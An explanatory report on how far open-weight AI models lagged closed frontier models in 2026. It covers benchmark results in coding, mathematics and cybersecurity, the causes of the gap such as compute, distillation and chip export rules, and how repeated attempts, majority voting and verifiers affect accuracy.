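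In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and said it performed roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, well within the margin of error of V4 Pro's 44%. Opus 4.8 scored 61%, GPT-5.5 78% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 80%. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models in Z.ai's comparison.

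On the mathematics competitions, by contrast, GLM-5.2 was close to the best closed models. It scored 98.6% on OTIS-AIME, against 100% for GPT-5.5, and 97.8% on SMT 2025, against 98.7%. On PUMaC 2024 it scored 95.5%, the lowest of the five models CAISI compared but only about two points behind the leader, Mythos Preview. CAISI used a short prompt supplied by Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence rating. Without it the scores were 5 to 10% lower, as they would be for a local user who doesn't know about the prompt.

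CAISI's estimate of the open models' overall lag fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, while their score on PortBench, CAISI's private software test, did not change. PortBench is a single test with wide margins of error, but it is the closest in CAISI's suite to a long engineering job on unseen material.

### Scores in cybersecurity

Governments have tested open models more often in cybersecurity than in any other technical field. These tests are relevant to hard reasoning in general because the tasks are long, the results are checkable, and a model has to sustain a plan over many steps.

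AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on 70 short security tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On a simulated corporate network that takes an attacker 32 steps to get through, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The lag had shortened since AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, when open models were six to ten months behind. AISI thinks its setup slightly underrates open models because it did not tune its software to them.

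These lags can understate the distance to the current frontier. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026, but in April Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has recorded. An open model could therefore be only four months behind and still score far below the best closed models.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On a simulated network with 32 steps, K3 completed 17 steps on average, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the best American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole network in one attempt out of ten, while the most capable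 closed models finished it in six or seven.

K3's overall cyber rating in the joint test has a wide margin of error. It comes from ExploitBench alone, because K3's hosting arrangements limited what the institutes could run. The institutes also switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, so they would be refused help with tasks the models solved in the test.

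When Epoch AI published its estimate of a six-to-seven-month cybersecurity lag on October 16, the best open model on its index was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro a week later. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that it scored 64% on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, up from 41% for K3. On CyberGym-E2E-AA, one of the firm's security benchmarks, it scored 95%, up from 58% for K3 and compared with 93% for a rival called Daybreak Blue. A benchmark on which models reach 95% can't show much about the gap between them. The government institutes have tested K3 but have not published a score for K3.1 Pro.

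### Kimi K3.1 Pro, task by task

When Moonshot introduced K3 in July, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* conceded that it trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The company was more confident in October. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the claim is that K3.1 Pro matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models. Moonshot published a long table of scores with the announcement, and 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reproduces much of it. The closed rivals are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, all at maximum effort, and the open ones are DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. These are some of the rows most relevant to technical work:

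| Benchmark | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 | 57.9 | 42.3 | 41.8 |
| SWE Marathon v1.1 | 51.7 | 46.3 | 42.5 | 45.6 | 40.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 75.5 | 74.2 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 66.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 70.0 | 67.7 | 57.2 | 65.6 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
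| BioMysteryBench | 80.6 | 81.9 | 78.9 | 81.6 | 80.0 | 79.6 |
| PostTrain Bench v1.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 41.9 | 44.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 40.0 | 15.7 | 8.1 |
| ProgramBench | 31.5 | 65.0 | 50.0 | 53.5 | 29.1 | 19.0 |

Franzen warns that Moonshot compiled its table from its own runs and from scores published elsewhere, with different agent software and test conditions. Such differences can change scores drastically. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, Moonshot reports 85.7% for K3.1 Pro with Python, while Artificial Analysis reports 31% because it credits an answer only if it meets every criterion. Small leads in Moonshot's table therefore mean little. Large deficits are more believable, since Moonshot had no reason to exaggerate them.

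Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of 66 practical tasks that an agent carries out in a terminal. K3.1 Pro matched Opus 5.5 and beat the other two closed models. Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark separately and got 67% for K3.1 Pro and 64% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, so K3.1 Pro's good score does not depend on Moonshot's setup.

Terminal-Bench-Science has the same format, with 70 tasks from five scientific domains, but the results were very different. K3.1 Pro was 25 points behind Opus 5.5 and 30 behind GPT-6 Astra. Astra's odds of success were about three and a half times K3.1 Pro's, and the ratio would be larger if the gap held for every task. K3.1 Pro was about level with Fable 5.1, the model it matches on Raschka's scale. The other open models did poorly, with DeepSeek at 15.7% and GLM-5.3 at 8.1%. This row of the table is the most relevant one for someone choosing a local model for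 scientific computing.

Terminal-Bench-Science also makes up 15% of the current Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. On Moonshot's figures, this benchmark alone would put K3.1 Pro almost four index points behind Opus 5.5. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the model 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the index in early December. If those models, which are newer than Opus 5.5, do no better than it on Terminal-Bench-Science, the benchmark would account for about a third of that gap.

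ProgramBench, a coding benchmark, has the largest gap in the table. Opus 5.5 scored 65.0 against K3.1 Pro's 31.5, about four times the odds, and even Fable 5.1 scored 22 points higher than K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro's score was close to that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which it beats easily on Terminal-Bench 4.0. So its ability in one kind of agentic coding does not reliably carry over to another, and an average over the coding tests would hide this.

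Open models also led on some tests. K3.1 Pro had the highest score on SWE Marathon, a test of extended coding, by more than five points. On DeepSWE, the DeepSeek model beat all three closed models as well as K3.1 Pro. The leads on DeepSWE are small, but a user whose work resembles these tests has no clear reason to prefer a closed model.

*DAYJOB*, from the training-data supplier Surge AI, includes a harsher test of software judgment called sudo L7. Agents work through 60 tasks in unfamiliar systems, where they have to choose an architecture, notice hidden risks and recognise when technically correct code should not be shipped. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6%, Opus 5.5 45.6%, GPT-6 Astra 31.1% and K3.1 Pro 16.7%. Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1%, though, so the big gap is between a few leading models and the rest, open or closed.

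Real users' requests are another source of problems that models can't have memorised. The company Arena's leaderboard, Agent Arena, rates models on signs of success and failure in real agent sessions, including whether the user confirmed that the task was done, complained, or had to correct the agent, and how often the agent's commands failed. K3.1 Pro's rating draws on more than 17,500 sessions. It came first among open-weight models and thirteenth among all models, according to 问舟, with a net improvement of 5.1% over the average model, compared with 0.9% for K3. Many of the requests were probably routine, so the ranking measures usefulness more than the ability to solve hard problems, but thirteenth is well below the model's position in most of Moonshot's rows.

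All these comparisons predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so today's gaps are probably somewhat wider than the ones in the table.

### Research physics and expert questions

Two long-running benchmarks allow a comparison across 2026. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions written by specialists in many fields, and CritPt is the earlier version of the research-physics test CritPt v2. All the scores below are from Artificial Analysis. The April scores are taken directly from Artificial Analysis (2026), where the three leading open models were Kimi K2.6, MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the others are taken from Franzen's report.

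| Benchmark | Best of the three open models, April | GPT-5.5, April | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | Claude Opus 5.5, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 36% | 44% | 47% | 52% | 61% |
| CritPt | 12% | 27% | 23% | 25% | 32% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, open models improved by 16 points in six months, and closed models improved by about as much. In April, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 45%, nine points above the best open model. By July, the open model K3 had passed the closed models that led in April. In October, Opus 5.5 was nine points above the open K3.1 Pro, the same gap as in April.

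Open models made larger gains in physics, more than doubling their score, but K3.1 Pro's 25% in October was still two points below GPT-5.5's April score. That difference could easily be chance on a test with so few problems. Even if the two models are equal, K3.1 Pro was about six months behind on research physics, compared with 64 days on Raschka's broad index. Comparing open models with Opus 5.5 also understates their distance from the physics frontier, because GPT-6 Astra led CritPt v2 in October, though scores on that version are not comparable with the ones above.

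K3.1 Pro trails Opus 5.5 by nine points on Artificial Analysis's run of Humanity's Last Exam, but leads it by two in Moonshot's run with tools. The obvious explanation is that much of the exam tests specialised knowledge, and a model that can search or compute needs to store less of it in its parameters. The difference could also arise because the questions are public, so a model that can search the web may find the answers, or because the two sets of scores come from different testers. If the first explanation is right, tools help K3.1 Pro more than they help Opus 5.5 on this kind of question, which is encouraging for anyone planning to run an open model with good software around it.

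K3 and K3.1 Pro share the same underlying model, so comparing them shows the effect of extra training more clearly than comparing rival models would. K3.1 Pro is K3 after a much larger round of reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and an automatic check rewards success), which Moonshot spread over hundreds of domains. Moonshot also replaced some of the attention layers so that the model could process long texts more efficiently. In Artificial Analysis's tests, the extra training raised the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 13% to 67%. It added five points on Humanity's Last Exam, two on the scientific programming test SciCode, and two on the research physics test CritPt. Franzen interprets this as better execution of tasks without an equally large improvement in reasoning. Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check appears to have greatly improved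 the model's skill at similar tasks but done very little for its research physics.

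## Why training leaves open models behind

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict trillions of tokens of general text, which gives it most of its knowledge and produces a base model. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions and work through problems, largely by reinforcement learning. Someone who downloads the finished model can give it better prompts and tools, but can change what its parameters store only by training it further. Most explanations of the lag therefore concern what developers can afford to do in these two stages.

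### A tenfold gap in compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers of closed models rarely publish it, so outsiders estimate it from clues such as the model's size, its price and the developer's hardware. Epoch AI marks its records "confident", "likely" or "speculative". These are some of its figures from May 2026, with each model's score at that time on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

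| Model | Access | Released | Operations (× 10²⁴) | Epoch's label | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | closed | March 2023 | 21 | likely | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | closed | February 2025 | 33 | likely | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | open | May 2025 | 4.0 | confident | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | closed | July 2025 | 500 | speculative | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | August 2025 | 4.9 | confident | 140.8 |
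| GPT-5 | closed | August 2025 | 66 | speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | January 2026 | 5.8 | likely | 148.2 |

By these estimates, GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. If the GPT-5 figure is wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the ratio could be from 4 to 34. Epoch has no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so outsiders can't say with much confidence how the ratio has changed since.

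Compute clearly doesn't decide everything. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5 came out, and it beat Grok 4 with about a ninetieth of the estimated compute. Extra compute seems to let a developer reach a given score first. Methods improve so quickly that a developer with a tenth of the compute can reach the same score later, but by then the leaders have improved further.

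The cleanest comparison comes from OpenAI, which released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5. The same company, with the same researchers and trade secrets, put about 13 times as much compute into GPT-5, which it kept closed, and GPT-5 scored nine points higher. Part of the lag therefore exists because the companies with the most compute mostly choose not to release the weights of their best models. The lag would shrink at once if one of them did.

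According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic's total compute spending in 2025 was also over ten times that of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Most of an AI company's compute goes to experiments, so a lab with less money can test fewer ideas.

Better methods can make up some of the difference. Moonshot estimates that K3's new architecture and training recipe made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2. One ingredient is Attention Residuals, which lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this design needed 20% less training compute to match a standard one, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. A 2.5-fold gain would turn a tenfold gap into a fourfold one if closed developers didn't improve their own methods. But Moonshot published the design, so closed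 developers can use it too.

Followers have two advantages. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that catching up is cheaper than inventing the next method, and that Chinese labs can devote more of their compute to training because they have fewer customers to serve. Epoch's spending data only partly supports the first point, since MiniMax and Zhipu still spent much more on experiments than on final training runs. Even a lab that understood a new closed model perfectly on release day would also have to run its own training, which Epoch AI supposes would take three months. The average lag of four to six months is only one to three months longer than that.

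### What more reinforcement learning bought

Reinforcement learning uses environments, each with a task, tools for working on it and an automatic check of the result. The training algorithm makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. This uses a lot of compute because the model has to generate every attempt in full.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which kept K3's base model, is the best public case of a developer scaling up post-training. In its announcement, Moonshot AI reports "substantially larger post-training compute" but doesn't say how much larger. The largest gain was on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Artificial Analysis measured a rise of more than 50 points. On Moonshot's own test, which uses deliberately difficult prompts, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% to 8.3%.

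Other gains were much smaller. On Moonshot's private test of long coding jobs, the score rose only from 56% to 61%, and performance on research physics barely improved. Terminal-Bench's strict checks may explain some of the contrast, because a modest gain in reliability can take a model from zero to full marks on a task it used to fail by one detail. Automatic checks are also much easier to write for terminal tasks than for original arguments in physics.

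According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot's researchers had argued that open models had refined their reinforcement learning while staying at around a trillion parameters, and would hit a ceiling if they continued that way. Moonshot responded by building K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters. The small physics gain in K3.1 Pro is what one would expect if the base model sets much of the limit on research problems, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish that.

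Lambert reports that the leading American labs also pay enormous sums for new environments and datasets, and that the labs close behind them, many of them Chinese, buy the same material later at a steep discount. The followers therefore stay competitive on established kinds of task but reach new ones late. He expects the delay to matter more as training moves into accounting, law and healthcare, which have no equivalent of the huge public stock of computer code.

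### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the strict form, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Closed services don't normally reveal all of these probabilities, so rivals train on the teacher's written answers instead. They can also use the teacher to grade the student's work.

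DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1, training smaller Qwen2.5 models on R1's output. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, out of 671 billion in total. Epoch AI compares the results on two mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
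| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model kept most of its teacher's ability on MATH but scored close to chance on graduate science questions. A plausible reason is that MATH problems use a limited set of standard methods, which models can learn well from worked examples, while science questions also require facts, and storing facts takes parameters.

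The same reasoning suggests why distillation works better for kinds of task that models can already solve than for new ones. The student trains only on answers to questions its developer thought to ask, and the teacher can give good examples only of what it can already do. Long agent tasks are harder to copy because the student has to learn to recover from its own mistakes, which differ from the teacher's. Epoch, citing Lambert, concludes that a developer still needs to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

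People disagree about how much of the lag distillation closes. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that it cuts the compute needed by a factor of several, but not ten. The amount of text is not an obstacle, since about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder thinks K3's weak cybersecurity results fit the accusation, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, which would leave few examples of that skill in Claude's answers.

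Lambert believes that distillation contributed little to K3. The release dates support this view. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, which left little time to collect answers, train on them and test the result. K3.1 Pro's results also weaken the argument from cybersecurity. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%. Moonshot AI traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, so K3 may simply have had too little such training.

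The best evidence that distillation matters is what happened when closed developers began blocking it. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but missed that date partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is one anonymous account, but it is hard to see why the safeguards would delay a model that didn't depend on distillation. Distillation probably shortens the lag meaningfully for some developers, and more on familiar tasks than on research.

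### Customers and benchmarks

A closed developer with millions of paying users sees what people ask for and where its model fails. Even where contracts forbid training on customers' text, staff can build new training environments that target those failures. The developer of a downloadable model learns much less, because copies running on users' own servers send no data back. Moonshot gets some of this feedback through its own apps, but its business is smaller than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

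The evidence for this cause is circumstantial. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that K3 could outscore Fable 5 on their own selection of benchmarks, but they preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this preference partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to benchmarks being an imperfect measure of real work. Neither explanation isolates the effect of customer data.

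Training aimed at public benchmarks is easier to document. A developer without the test questions can still build many environments that closely resemble the benchmark's tasks and let the model practise on them. Cloutier and colleagues call this an easy way to raise scores on public tests. Lambert similarly predicts that Chinese labs can keep up wherever someone can build an environment that mirrors a test in the Artificial Analysis index. Unlike a memorised answer, the resulting skill is genuine, but it may not extend far beyond tasks of that type.

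Moonshot published 35 benchmark results when it launched K3, 24 of them for vision or agent tasks, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics test among them. When Epoch ran the research-level FrontierMath problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a closed model that was seven months old. Closed labs also train for benchmarks, so benchmark training explains only part of the difference. Lambert's impression is that the leading Chinese labs focus on benchmarks slightly more, because they gain the most from appearing to be close behind.

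### Abilities that developers hold back

Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's security skills by removing security-related data from both the general training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping ordinary coding tasks. A version trained with that data solved 90.5% of the exploit tasks within three attempts, compared with 81% for the released model. Removing the data lowered the score by about ten points but left K3.1 Pro far ahead of K3, so it explains little of the overall gap.

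Moonshot's release policy could matter more than the cut it says it made to K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. The company doesn't want open weights to advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A developer that follows such a rule will always lag by some minimum in hacking ability, however good its training becomes. The underlying problem, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, is that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

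Closed developers hold back whole models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, but the public got Fable 5, a related model with more safety training, only on June 9, 105 days later. Raschka's 64-day lag for K3.1 Pro counts from the public release of Fable 5.1. If Anthropic's staff also had Fable 5.1 for 105 days before its release, the full lag was 169 days, minus however long Moonshot had K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights.

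Such delays are not new. OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it. The published lag has therefore long understated the distance to the best model in existence. It is still the right figure for someone choosing a model today, since nobody can buy access to a model that its developer keeps private. But unreleased models affect how long a local copy will stay competitive, because a closed developer can widen the gap at any time by releasing one.

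### The November 2026 chip rule

American export controls already restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and Chinese developers have got round them by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. In November, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls issued a rule to close that route (BIS, 2026). Since November 19, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

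*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across linked data centres. Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. At 40% of peak speed, they would take more than seven months to perform the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch estimates for training Kimi K2.5, and K3 is much larger.

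Moonshot expects to go a year or longer between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all overseas computing, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, could be delayed until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai meanwhile released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times larger.

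A longer interval between releases increases the lag even if each new model catches up as far as the last one did. Going from six months to twelve would add three months to the average lag and six to the maximum. These expectations come from anonymous sources and concern a rule less than three weeks old, and enforcement may be uneven. Other Chinese developers could fill the gaps between Moonshot's releases if they keep their own access to chips. The rule doesn't restrict American developers such as Amazon, but Ergo is further behind than K3.1 Pro, so the best open model would probably still fall further behind the frontier.

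### Fine-tuning at home

Owners of an open model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. A server with eight H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, would need about 58 years to repeat Kimi K2.5's training. Fine-tuning takes far less computation. Training requires roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the same server could fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens, about the amount needed to distil R1, in around three days.

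That makes specialisation realistic for a university department, which could teach a model its file formats, notation and preferred methods, or train it on a recurring calculation that a program can check. On that narrow job, the model might beat a closed one that has never seen the department's data. But Lambert warns that customisation loses most of its value if closed models get too far ahead in general ability. Moonshot trained across hundreds of domains on far more hardware and still did not match closed models in research physics, so a department is unlikely to close that gap with a few thousand examples of its own.

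## What repeated attempts, voting and checking can add

An owner who can't afford to train a model further can still run it more than once. Models choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get a different, and sometimes better, answer on the next run. Researchers call the computation spent on answering test-time compute. Extra test-time compute can make up for a weaker model only if the model produces a right answer at least occasionally and there is a way to recognise that answer among the wrong ones.

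### The chance that one attempt succeeds

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per attempt (p) | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | Attempts needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | over 99.9% | 4 |
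| 5% | 56% | 96% | 14 |
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% | 693 |

Sixteen attempts nearly guarantee at least one success on a problem the model solves one time in five, but they barely help on a problem it solves one time in a thousand.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and it can be badly wrong if p is a model's average score on a whole test. Suppose a model averages about 20% on each of two tests. On the first, it has a 20% chance of solving each problem, so 16 attempts solve 97% of them. On the second, it always solves a fifth of the problems and has a 0.1% chance of solving each of the others, so 16 attempts raise its score only to 21%.

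Hard tests tend to resemble the second case because all the attempts come from the same parameters. A model that never learned the theorem a problem depends on, or that misreads the question, will probably make the same mistake every time, so its p on that problem is close to zero, however well it does on average.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) gave an early demonstration on SWE-bench Lite, a set of issues from real software projects. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts, when the best single-attempt result was 43%. If the model had had a 15.9% chance on every issue, 250 attempts would have solved them all. An issue with about a 0.3% chance of being solved on each attempt has an even chance of remaining unsolved after 250, so most of the remaining 44% were probably at least that hard for the model.

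Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained why average success rates improve so slowly with more attempts. On any single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k, which they confirmed on 128 mathematics problems. The average failure rate over many problems shrinks much more slowly, roughly in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b. They proved that this happens when enough problems have a single-attempt success rate p very close to zero, and that b depends on how densely problems cluster there. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, b would be 1, and ten times as many attempts would cut failures to about a tenth. If b were 0.5, the same cut would take a hundred times as many attempts.

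### GPT-5's 32 runs on FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, suits this kind of experiment because its answers are mostly large integers or complicated expressions that a model can't guess. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 problems in the benchmark's first three tiers. One run solved 29% of them. The share solved at least once rose to 35% after two runs, 39% after four, 43% after eight, 45% after 16 and 46% after 32. A further 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no run had solved all failed.

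Other models didn't add much. Epoch pooled all 127 runs it had, from several developers' models, and found that together they had solved 57% of the problems. GPT-5's 32 runs had solved only one problem that no other group of runs had. The exception was ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that no other model did, probably because it was the only one that could search the web. Models from different companies evidently fail on many of the same problems, so a second open model is unlikely to solve most of the problems the first one misses.

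According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.4 scored 47.6% on the same three tiers. OpenAI released it seven months after GPT-5, so giving the older model 32 attempts produced roughly the same gain as seven months of progress. Open models lag by about that long on hard tests. However, Epoch counted a problem as solved if any of the 32 answers matched the answer key, which a user with a new problem wouldn't have.

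Errors in the test also explain some of the ceiling. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections were made in 2026. Digital Applied (2026) reports that scores rose for all models, while their ranking stayed broadly the same. When the answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong however many attempts a model makes, so GPT-5's real limit was probably higher than 46%. That limit was also specific to GPT-5. On the corrected version of Tier 4, the hardest tier, Epoch AI now lists a best score of 100%, while GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that uses more compute, gets 20%.

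### Voting for the most common answer

The simplest way to choose among many answers is to return the most common one, which researchers call self-consistency. It can work even if most attempts are wrong, because wrong answers usually differ from one another. If 30% of a model's answers are right and the other 70% are scattered over dozens of values, a vote over many attempts almost always picks the right one.

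Voting fails when the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. Suppose that 30% of its answers are right, 40% make the same mistake, and the rest are scattered among other wrong answers. A vote over 64 attempts is then right only about 17% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 is almost never right.

Voting often lowers a model's expected accuracy on individual hard science questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew at least 64 answers to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions from two small open models not trained as reasoning models. Compared with a single attempt, voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because a minority of questions gained a lot, one of them by 70 points. Voting did worst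 in chemistry, where it lowered accuracy on about two thirds of the questions.

Bahuguna then tried accepting the answer early if the first eight attempts mostly agreed, and otherwise voting over all 64. This was no more accurate than always voting over 64. Even where the answers agreed most, Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%. So if 60 of 64 answers agree, that shows what such a model tends to answer, but on a hard question it is weak evidence that the answer is right.

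Those models are small and old, and a reasoning trace has two opposing effects on voting. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested Qwen3 models with and without a reasoning trace, using the same parameters. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on a standard set of mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 30% to 49%. But reasoning also made the models right more often. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%.

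On the mathematics set, voting over eight answers instead of taking one removed about a quarter of the errors, with or without reasoning. Reasoning models gained only 1.1 percentage points because they were already about 95% accurate. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers with signs of confidence, such as a high probability for the answer's tokens. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and test reliably beat a plain vote.

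*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) measured how much choosing better among a model's repeated answers could improve on a majority vote. The study tested three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 150 recent competition mathematics questions. A vote over 16 answers was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer appeared somewhere among the 16 in 87.7% of cases. A perfect selector would have added about nine percentage points. In the other 12% of cases, all 16 answers were wrong, so no selector could have helped.

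Ma and Zhang then tried different ways of generating eight more answers, and replaced the voted answer if enough of the eight agreed on another one. More reasoning by the same model hardly ever changed anything. Having the model write programs to compute the answer, and running them, worked better. When six of the eight programs had to agree, this corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 questions and made no right answers wrong. Using a more accurate second model corrected up to nine per 100. But for the weakest of the three models, the combination was still less accurate than a vote over the second model's eight answers alone. In that case, an owner with the hardware for the second model would have done better to run it from the start.

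All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion, is right more often, so voting should make its results worse on fewer problems, but a model of any size can give one particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

### Checking with a language model

A verifier can do what a vote cannot, which is to pick out a right answer that only one attempt in a hundred produced. It needs to be very accurate to do this. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are right, and that a checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 10 are right and 990 are wrong. The checker accepts 9 of the right ones and about 50 of the wrong ones, so only about 15% of the accepted answers are right. In general, if the checker accepts a share a of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, the chance that an accepted answer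 is right is

ap / (ap + f(1 − p)).

More attempts don't help with this problem. If someone keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, that answer will still be right only 15% of the time. A stricter checker helps a lot. If it accepts 0.1% of wrong answers instead of 5%, about 90% of accepted answers are right. The original checker is also much more useful with a stronger model. If 20% of the model's answers are right, 82% of those the checker accepts are right.

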